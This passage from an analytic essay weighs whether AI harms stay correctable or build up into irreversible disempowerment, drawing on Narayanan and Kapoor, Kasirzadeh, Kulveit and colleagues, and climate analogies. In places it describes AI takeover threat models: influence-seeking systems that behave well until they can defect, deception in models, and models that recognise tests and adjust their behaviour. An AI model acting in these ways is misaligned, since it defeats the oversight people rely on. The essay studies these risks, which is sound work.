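That last argument holds for clumsy systems, but a system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards would pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some deception has already appeared in leading models. They call it an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. Whether such methods will keep up is an open technical question that the distinction between capability and power cannot settle. The distinction does show that a loss of control would depend on human decisions, but thousands of separate organisations make those decisions, and some of them will be careless.

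### Why superintelligence is a poor guide to policy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They argue that people have always extended their abilities with tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. In chess, the human partner adds almost nothing because speed of calculation decides the game. They think few important tasks are like chess. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about forecasting now seems less likely to hold than it did then.

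Narayanan and Kapoor also object to treating the chance of an AI takeover like the chance of a nuclear war. No observation made today could reveal whether a nuclear war will happen. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, in the same class as the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and more measurement settled the question. Similarly, the true risk of misalignment may be zero, and research could help to find out. This is a good reason to fund research but a weaker one to delay precautions, since the true risk may also be high.

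Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection doesn't depend on either point. A government that fears superintelligence will want few developers and central control. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the same policy concentrates power and creates single points of failure, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s let one computer worm infect machines everywhere. But spreading AI widely would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They conclude that no compromise addresses both fears, and favour resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

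### A race without a finish line

At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) cites the remark as the most blatant expression of the AI race. The main reason to doubt that there is such a race to win comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology makes a country powerful when its use spreads through the whole economy, regardless of who invented it.

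Ding's cases include the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in much of the era's most advanced science, especially chemistry, but American firms were better at spreading machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of practically trained engineers. The United States became the leading economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to the rivalry between the United States and China. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind in models, and they did not expect the American lead to last, because AI techniques leak easily. The more durable American advantage lay in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training, which help firms put AI to use. The Manhattan Project's goal was an atomic bomb, whose explosion nobody could mistake and which changed world politics at once. According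 to AI Snake Oil, AGI differs because people already disagree about whether existing systems qualify, and declaring that it had arrived would change nothing by itself.

If Ding is right, the advantage of being first is smaller than racing governments believe, and they have less reason to cut corners on safety. But his evidence concerns economic strength over decades. A state that wants to break into a rival's networks needs only a capable model and a small team, not wide adoption across its economy. His argument also assumes that a technology spreads only as fast as a country's engineers and managers can put it to use, whereas in the scenario where one country outgrows the world, AI does much of that work itself.

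### How people repair the harms

The positive claim is that AI's harms, even serious ones, become visible while they are still local, and that liability, standards and adaptation then repair them faster than new ones build up. Liability makes the firm that causes a harm pay for it, standards set out how other firms can avoid it, and adaptation is what users and institutions learn to do differently.

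Cars are a good example, though their harms were corrected slowly. In the early decades, people didn't regard safety as the manufacturer's job. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in the early 1920s to under 6 in 1966, the year Congress passed a law on federal vehicle standards, and have since fallen to between 1 and 1.5. Better roads, driver licensing and experience caused much of the decline before federal standards existed. Even so, about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when the law passed.

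Competition that leads companies to neglect safety is also an old problem. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners cut corners while other people suffered the harm, and regulation largely removed the advantage of doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same mechanism in self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compare, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, but licensing plausibly explains the result, because a firm without a licence cannot operate.

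They extend the argument to governments. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a country that runs an unsafe reactor mainly endangers its own people. But a reactor accident can also harm other countries, as in 1986, when fallout from the Chernobyl disaster crossed much of Europe.

Proponents of this view themselves offer social media as a counterexample. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble social media more than cars, and people may not notice the harm or agree on its cause in time to correct it.

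### Does software break the pattern?

Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild to use electricity, whereas a software company can release a model worldwide in an afternoon. Makrehchi (2025) warns in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI failures can spread globally in hours. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that making a technology available doesn't mean people will use it much. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but a survey they cite found that it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

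Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this answers a worry about jobs but not one about criminals. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market in 2026 but argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps defenders more than attackers. Automated tools have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and although anyone could download them, they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers may gain an advantage for a time, putting schools, hospitals and power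 grids at real risk. Whether the harms of misuse can be corrected therefore depends on how quickly defenders act, and slow diffusion could even make those harms worse if hospitals are slower than criminals to use the new tools.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

If AI can do the work of engineers, managers and trainers, it can also do the work that diffusion requires. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no task that AI could not learn, including managing other AI systems, because developers can pay people to record themselves at work and then train AI on the recordings. In the hypothetical example, if AI not only sped up invention but also cut product development from 5 years to 1 and diffusion from 20 years to 5, the total would drop from 27 years to 6.2.

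Narayanan and Kapoor answer that some of the delay is not caused by a shortage of skilled labour. Drug trials are slow because patients' bodies take time to respond, and societies will not let companies experiment freely on people. Even the podcaster Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, accepts part of this argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he agrees that current models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. The Internet Governance Project, which is sceptical of runaway AI, pointed in June 2026 to American unemployment of only 4.3%. This is weak evidence, because unemployment would also be low just before a sudden change.

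In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. This changes his emphasis more than his position, since he and Kapoor had already written in 2025 that they could be wrong about self-improvement and had called for early warning systems. He still denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

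The condition matters because informed people think it may well fail. In a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's estimate is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's median forecast, but even a one-in-five chance that the historical pattern breaks within a few years is too large for a government to plan on the median alone.

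Makrehchi suggests three signs that would show the gradual pattern was breaking: systems improving their own training without human oversight, harm growing faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it, and labour markets and courts that normally adapt over years being overwhelmed by change within months. By the time the third sign was clear, though, much of the time to respond would be gone.

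### Does competition punish the cautious?

Competition may penalize caution, since a hospital that tests an AI tool for three years may lose patients to one that tests it for three months. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves reject human approval of every AI decision, partly because a firm that insisted on it would be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They hope to rely instead on less burdensome controls, such as monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong, and on sector-by-sector regulation that removes the reward for recklessness.

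That is a good answer for a hospital or an airline, which a regulator can punish, but a much weaker one for competition between states. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a government in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win, though in 2025 they saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI. Their essay leaves out competition between rival armies, which no regulator oversees.

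### What normal technologies left behind

Past upheavals are limited evidence that AI's harms can be corrected. Makrehchi lists upheavals from the printing press to nuclear weapons and finds that societies eventually absorbed each of them into new rules and institutions. But the list is biased, because a catastrophe that ended civilisation would have left nobody to record it. Societies can also absorb a change without undoing it. Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that people can keep shaping how they use AI, and they expect severe disruption, as in the Industrial Revolution, when harsh factory conditions helped give rise to socialism.

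Factory laws eventually ended most child labour in industrial countries, because inspectors could see the children and knew who employed them. The same factories also emitted carbon dioxide, but nobody could see the damage it did, and each chimney contributed little. Some of that gas is still in the air. Many power stations burned coal, so electrification, the standard example of a technology whose dangers people learned to manage, also contributed to one of the hardest industrial harms to reverse.

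## The case that gradual harms can end in irreversible loss

No single coal-fired power station changed the climate, and people who hold the accumulation-to-collapse view think AI could likewise cause a catastrophe without any single system being responsible. Their argument, which has two main versions, holds even if AI improves smoothly and spreads slowly. Kasirzadeh describes harms that weaken society until a shock brings it down. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that never collapses, but whose institutions gradually stop depending on people and so stop serving them.

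### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

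The hypotheses differ in where the disturbance starts, how it spreads and how the catastrophe unfolds. In the decisive case, the disturbance has one source. Kasirzadeh uses Bostrom's example of an imaginary system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power grids to make more of them. The disturbance reaches every part of society and only gets worse, since each resource the system gains makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each cause local trouble, which spreads along particular connections, for example from a faulty trading program to the banks that rely on it. Society may partly recover from each episode, but it becomes a little less able to cope with the next.

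To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040 in a thought experiment whose numbers are not forecasts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

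The scenario makes the interactions easy to picture, but it illustrates the trigger poorly. Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is not modest, and it could cause a disaster in a healthy society too. The accumulated harms make a difference only if the world of 2025 would have recovered from the same attack.

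### Whether a collapse would be permanent

One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why it would last, so it answers only half of the objection. In the pandemic, world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its previous level in 2021, partly because the connections that carried the virus also carried vaccines and research. Recovery from a far worse shock is less certain. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models futures in which civilisation collapses and recovers, but including recovery in a model is not evidence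 that recovery would happen.

Kasirzadeh could have given the stronger reply that a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected neighbours to help, and that its cause might persist. A regime that took power in the chaos could use AI to entrench itself, or uncontrolled AI systems could keep running. In both cases, though, the accumulated harms would explain only how society reached the disaster, and lock-in or loss of control would explain why it couldn't recover.

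### Thresholds that nobody has specified

The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is an advantage of her model, because it directs researchers towards compounding effects, critical thresholds and early warning signs. She also recommends testing the hypothesis with computer simulations. But she treats the value of the thresholds as outside the scope of her paper, saying only that setting them would require risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and regular updating. Without thresholds the hypothesis is very hard to refute, because ten years without a collapse could mean either that society is coping or that it is becoming fragile unnoticed.

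The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offers a more concrete model in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). She compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so shortages did not cause the kind of failures that would have led to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell past a tipping point.

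Her example seriously challenges the correctable-accumulation view, which relies on harms becoming visible while they are still local. If a system absorbs small shocks well, people may have no accidents to learn from until a very large one.

After the financial crisis, stress tests became an important tool for central banks. They estimate whether a bank would survive a sudden shock, such as a fall in property prices. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar measures of how vulnerable social systems are to AI. This partly rescues Kasirzadeh's reply, because a stress test measures resilience without waiting for a disaster. But a central bank knows what a commercial bank owns and owes, and can calculate how much money that bank could afford to lose. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a court system or for public trust. Vredenburgh adds that a vague threshold makes caution difficult,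 because each new use of AI adds only a little risk and none seems to be the one that crosses it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that needs no triggering event. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot function without them. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do all of this work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states.

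Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out, because it loses the people who spread it. AI systems could go on spreading such an ideology whatever it did to people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever and still vote, but their wishes have little effect on what the economy produces or the government does. In the absolute kind, they struggle to afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and other resources. The relative kind is easy to miss, because economic growth and crime figures might both improve. It would also be hard to reverse, because people would need powers they had already lost. Once firms and police forces were automated, for example, people could no longer force change by going on strike or by winning police officers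 over to their protests.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty but leave people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or similar income instead of taxes on their citizens' work.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" is wrong about at least Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries spend heavily on their citizens but allow them little political power, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before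 it found any. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, the strength of a country's institutions when the money arrives may matter a great deal.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

Both mechanisms appear in an earlier essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano described two kinds of failure other than a sudden takeover by a single malicious system, which he thought was probably the wrong picture.

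He calls one "going out with a whimper". Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, for instance, and the AI might do so by suppressing complaints. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to understand, so correcting them also requires AI, which again pursues whatever is easy to measure. People may never agree that something has gone wrong, since many of them really are getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues cite the essay as a forerunner of their own argument.

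In the other failure, "going out with a bang", some AI systems come to seek influence and behave well for as long as that is the best way to gain it. Then a war or a cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. This resembles the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but Christiano also explains why it would be permanent, which she does not. The influence-seeking systems are still there afterwards and are too sophisticated to remove. Christiano also warns that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

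In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared delegating work to AI with taking on 100 billion employees. He argued that people could not go back, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems could stop them. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would also oppose going back.

The essay is about what happens if developers fail to align AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even successful alignment would not be enough, because an AI system that faithfully served a company would still help it replace its workers and lobby against regulation.

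### Who would end up with the power

The researcher Tom Davidson disputes this in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. As the main customers, these owners will also decide which culture sells. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI could warn them and help them cooperate. He therefore expects that a disaster would come from misaligned AI or from a small group with extreme power. He guesses that those outcomes are about ten times more likely than everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI.

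Defenders of the argument answer that owning something is different from controlling it. British tax officials still collect money in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. This example also supports the argument's critics, because English kings lost their power through visible conflict. Parliament's supporters beheaded one in 1649, and its allies drove out another in 1688. Kulveit and colleagues cite a better case, the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position and without anyone having to seize its land.

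Davidson's objection narrows the claim more than it refutes it. He accepts that competition could take power away from most people without anyone staging a coup. It would make little difference to those people whether machines or thirty executives held that power. The loss could also be practically irreversible in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense, because most people would want to undo it but couldn't, and the executives would have no reason to.

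*the many paths to permanent disempowerment* (2025) sets out eight ways people could lose power permanently even if developers knew how to build AI that accepts being shut down. In some of them, the people who control the off-switch don't use it, perhaps because they profit from leaving the AI on or depend on it too heavily. By contrast, a commenter on the LessWrong post *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* writes that corrigible AI, meaning AI that always lets people correct it or shut it down, would solve exactly this kind of problem.

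### Whether people would respond in time

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its scenario, governments rush to help industries in visible collapse and overlook the slow decline in people's economic role. Elections continue for decades, but representatives only approve what algorithms recommend. The scenario is imagined, though, and it assumes the inattention that the paper is meant to explain.

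Two other papers suggest where the process might begin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models, predicts that people will lose work to teams of humans and AI before they lose it to AI alone. If the teams are more efficient, competition will favour them even when their output reflects human values less well. *Memetic Capture* (2026) expects the spiral to start with culture, because culture forms the values people use to govern the economy and the state. It presents social media as proof that this is already happening, but the evidence is disputed and does not prove it.

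The sociological objection is that people fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička complains that feedback always makes things worse in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but their resistance only leads to more of it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better than the United States because it protects workers more. He does not find this reassuring, because he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could be enough to set off serious conflict.

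Jedlička is right that a future without resistance is implausible, but his examples also support the theory he criticises. The Luddites lost after the British government sent soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The writers were able to win limits on AI because the studios still needed them. Resistance seems to work best while the other side depends on the people who resist. If so, people would have to protect their influence before they are no longer needed.

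*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines one possible deadline, which it calls "breakaway". This is the point at which income from machines and AI can finance further automation without the savings from people's wages that now help to fund it. After that, a fall in wages would no longer slow automation by reducing the money available for it. Governments could still tax or restrict AI, so breakaway alone would not make the change irreversible.

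### How gradual pressure can cause a sudden and lasting change

Kasirzadeh mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden change from gradual causes, but does not apply it. The simplest equation with this behaviour and with hysteresis is

d*x*/d*t* = *a* + *x* − *x*³

The variable *x* is the state of society, and *a* is the pressure that AI puts on it. People can correct AI's harms when *x* is low but not when it is high. The left-hand side is the speed at which *x* changes, so *x* stays constant when the right-hand side is zero.

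If *a* is 0, this happens when *x* is −1, 0 or 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, like the bottoms of two valleys, so *x* returns to them after a small push. The state at 0 is the top of the hill between them. A shock that pushes society over the hilltop sends it into the other valley.

The table gives the positions of the lower valley and the hilltop as the pressure rises. The distance between them is the largest sudden shock society can recover from.

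| Pressure (*a*) | Lower valley | Hilltop | Largest survivable shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 0.11 |

By the last row, society has moved less than a fifth of the way towards the other valley, so it looks much as it did before. But the largest shock it can survive has fallen by almost 90%. This is the hidden loss of resilience that Kasirzadeh and Vredenburgh describe, and it explains how a modest trigger could be enough to push society into the other valley.

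If the pressure keeps rising, society will leave the lower valley without a trigger. Any resting state satisfies *a* = *x*³ − *x*, and for negative *x* the right-hand side is at most 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Once *a* passes that value, the lower valley disappears and *x* climbs to about 1.15. Reducing the pressure to 0.3 does not bring society back, and reducing it to zero only lowers *x* to 1. The upper valley disappears only when *a* falls below about −0.385, so returning requires a push in the opposite direction about as strong as the one from AI.

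Whether the change is practically irreversible depends on whether anything could push that hard, and on where society started. If strong courts and unions had put *a* at −0.5 before AI arrived, removing AI's pressure would be enough to restore the old state. The equation is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the change is reversible.

Applying the model to society would require separate measurements of *x* and *a*. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. It isn't clear which of the two variables these indicators measure, since a rise in AI's share of output could be a cause of disempowerment or a sign of it. Kulveit and colleagues also list the location of any tipping points as an open question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)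 proposes scoring human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). A low score would describe only the moment of assessment, and the loss would be permanent only if people also had no realistic way to regain their influence.

Researchers would also need evidence that society has two stable states. They could look for countries that settled into different states under similar pressure, or for one that failed to recover after the pressure fell. Slower recovery from small shocks would be another sign. In the model, recovery takes about ten times as long at a pressure of 0.38 as at zero. Ecologists can look for such patterns in lakes because they can compare many of them and add fertiliser to some. Researchers studying AI have only about 200 countries to compare, all of which influence one another, and none has adopted AI widely and then given it up.

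Society might instead follow a simpler equation, such as d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *x*, which has no threshold. Halving the pressure would then eventually halve the harm. Both equations predict a slow, modest change while the pressure is still low, so we could not tell from such a change which equation is right.

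## What the climate analogy shows and where it fails

Climate change, the standard example of harm that builds up slowly, is only partly gradual. The Earth's average temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Ice sheets, coral reefs and ocean currents respond less evenly, because some of them have thresholds beyond which they keep changing even if the warming stops. Someone who cites the climate as evidence that AI will leave people time to adjust is overlooking these thresholds.

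### How carbon dioxide builds up

People will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, an annual tally by more than 90 research institutions. Fossil fuels account for 38.2 billion tonnes, and changes in land use, such as deforestation, account for the rest. Fossil emissions fell slightly this year, partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies, but total emissions are still a record (Katz-Rosene, 2026, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*). The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air will reach 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its pre-industrial level.

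This stock drains at a rate that slows over time, unlike the one in the simple model of stock harms, which drained at a steady rate. Oceans and plants absorb about half of each year's emissions fairly quickly. The rest leaves much more slowly, and between 15% and 40% of the carbon dioxide people emit this century will still be in the air after a thousand years.

Warming depends on the running total of emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives a best estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The relationship is nearly linear because two effects roughly cancel. Each further tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, but oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it. Five years at the current rate would add about 217 billion tonnes and roughly 0.1°C of warming (0.45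 × 0.217). Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports the same figure from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

Halving emissions would halve the speed of warming but would not lower the temperature. If emissions stopped, the temperature would level off within years and stay near its peak for centuries. Most of the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide arrives within about a decade, but much of the harm takes far longer. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a book on world politics, notes that ice caps will keep melting and seas will keep rising after emissions reach net zero, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

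People could in principle reverse the warming by removing carbon dioxide from the air. But each year, methods other than planting trees and the like currently remove less than 30 minutes' worth of the world's fossil emissions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge irreversibility by what people could undo with the means they have. By that test, the warming so far is practically irreversible today but may not be in a hundred years.

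### Tipping elements

Climate scientists call a part of the Earth system with such a threshold a tipping element. Their estimates of the thresholds are rough. *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2°C for warm-water coral reefs, with a range of 1°C to 1.5°C. The other rows of the table come from a 2022 *Science* review led by David Armstrong McKay.

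| Tipping element | Threshold in °C of warming (range) | Time for the change to play out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | About a decade |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 500 to 13,000 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 1,000 to 15,000 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 15 to 300 years |

Long-term warming is now about 1.4°C (Carrier Management, 2026). The reefs have therefore probably passed their threshold, and the two ice sheets may have passed theirs without visible signs. This is the best physical example of passing a point of no return long before the harm is visible.

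Slow tipping elements can also tolerate a temporary overshoot. An ice sheet that takes thousands of years to melt may survive a few decades above its threshold if the temperature then comes back down, but a reef that dies within a decade will not, so the length of an overshoot matters as well as its height. It is unclear whether AI has any slow elements. A country might recover its skills and institutions after five years of relying too heavily on AI, but a regime that used those five years to automate its army would probably not reverse the change.

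### What carries over to AI

Writers who compare AI to climate change draw mostly on its politics: a harm with many contributors and delayed effects, contested science, countries that want others to pay for prevention, and companies that profit while the debate continues.

Countries have an incentive to free-ride on each other's emissions cuts. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and one country suffers 2% of it. Acting alone, that country gains $4 for each tonne it avoids, so it has no selfish reason to make a cut that costs $50, even though the world would be $150 better off. AI safety has some of this structure, since a developer that prevents a disaster protects everyone but pays for the prevention itself. If the disaster would kill the developer too, however, it has more reason to be careful than a polluter does. But a developer that slows down may lose the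 race, while a country that burns less coal only loses some money, and this makes the problem harder than ordinary free-riding.

Doubt about the risks has had different sources in climate and AI. Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company told the public that the science was highly uncertain. AI companies also have an interest in delaying regulation. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner who has recently started reading about AI, suggests that talk of an arms race with China gives American companies a convenient argument against strict rules. Yet much of the disagreement about AI is sincere. Narayanan and Kokotajlo disagree because the evidence is consistent with both their views, and several heads of AI companies have themselves warned of catastrophe, which oil executives rarely did.

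The same essay argues that climate campaigners expected too much from disasters. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistani floods of 2022 shocked people, then faded from the news without leading to policy changes on the scale of the problem. This counts against the view that visible harm leads to repair. The parallel with AI is only partial, however, because investigators can sometimes trace an AI failure to the firm responsible, while no single company caused the hurricane.

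### Where AI differs

A year of delay in climate policy adds about 0.02°C of warming. AI capabilities change much faster. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts set up by the UN, cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows three- to eightfold during a year of delay.

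AI also has fewer decisive actors. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts the billions of people who emit carbon with a handful of leading AI developers and "a dozen or two states that matter". By the UN panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The two problems differ less in how many governments have to agree, since China alone produces 32% of fossil emissions and four large emitters produce more than half. They differ more in what governments have to do after an agreement, because slowing the most advanced AI would at first mean changing what a few companies do, while cutting emissions means changing how billions of people heat their homes and travel.

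Climate campaigners long saw China as an obstacle to climate action, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. The essay concludes that dismissing a rival early can be a mistake. That seems right, but China stood to gain a growing export industry from clean energy, and nobody has found a way to make restraint in AI equally profitable.

AI policy lacks the agreed measure that climate policy has. Anyone can check the temperature record by taking measurements over time, and warming rises almost linearly with cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, so each tonne adds a known amount. Governments can therefore set a carbon budget. For 1.5°C, 150 billion tonnes remain, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. For AI, the obvious candidate is the computing power used to train a model, but a cap on it would not have limited recent gains. In *AI is advancing far faster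 than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found that these gains had come largely without bigger training runs. Test scores are not a reliable measure either, because some models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour.

Partial restraint also helps less reliably in AI than in climate. Each tonne of carbon dioxide not emitted reduces warming by about the same amount, whoever makes the cut, but the benefit of one AI developer's restraint depends on what its rivals do. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one does is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If one developer stops, the chance falls to 34%. But if the other four then hurry to win its customers and the risk from each rises to 13%, the chance is 43%, slightly higher than the original 41%. For the correctable harms of ordinary AI products, such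 as biased hiring software, partial restraint works much as it does for carbon.

### The trouble with 1.5°C

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The 1.5°C goal was a political choice, pushed for above all by small island states, but it gave campaigners a standard to hold governments to and is the basis for many national promises to reach net zero by 2050.

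It also led many people to picture a cliff. In 2018 the IPCC calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 45% by 2030 to stay on course for 1.5°C, and campaigners turned this into the slogan that the world had twelve years left. Then 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C. According to Eos, UNEP's September 2026 report, *Limiting Overshoot*, was its first to describe staying below the limit as impossible rather than unlikely. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports from a second UNEP publication in October that, even in the best case, warming would peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C, with only about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

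Scientists and officials have had to explain that passing 1.5°C does not mean defeat. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver, quoted by PBS, denied that it was "some magical climate cliff". UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, also quoted by PBS, said 1.5°C was still the goal but that people would have to bring temperatures back down to it. Others doubt that the new message will motivate anyone. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticizes *Limiting Overshoot* for hardly mentioning the phasing out of fossil fuels.

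People who worry about AI similarly focus on the arrival of AGI, and they argue at length about its date and definition. If a campaign is built on one date and that date passes quietly, opponents call the warning a false alarm. If its supporters come to believe the moment has passed, they may give up while there is still a good deal to save. *Notes from the other existential risk* proposes looking instead for preparations that would be useful whichever forecast is right.

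That is sensible advice, but the reassuring part may not apply to AI. Climate scientists can deny that there is a cliff at 1.5°C because they have estimated many separate thresholds and found them spread over several degrees. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI. If the transition view is correct, there may be a cliff, and "every bit helps" would be falsely reassuring.

### What three climate treaties achieved

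Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. It committed them to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but it did not define "dangerous" in degrees or tonnes and set no binding limits on emissions. It mainly set up annual conferences and national reporting.

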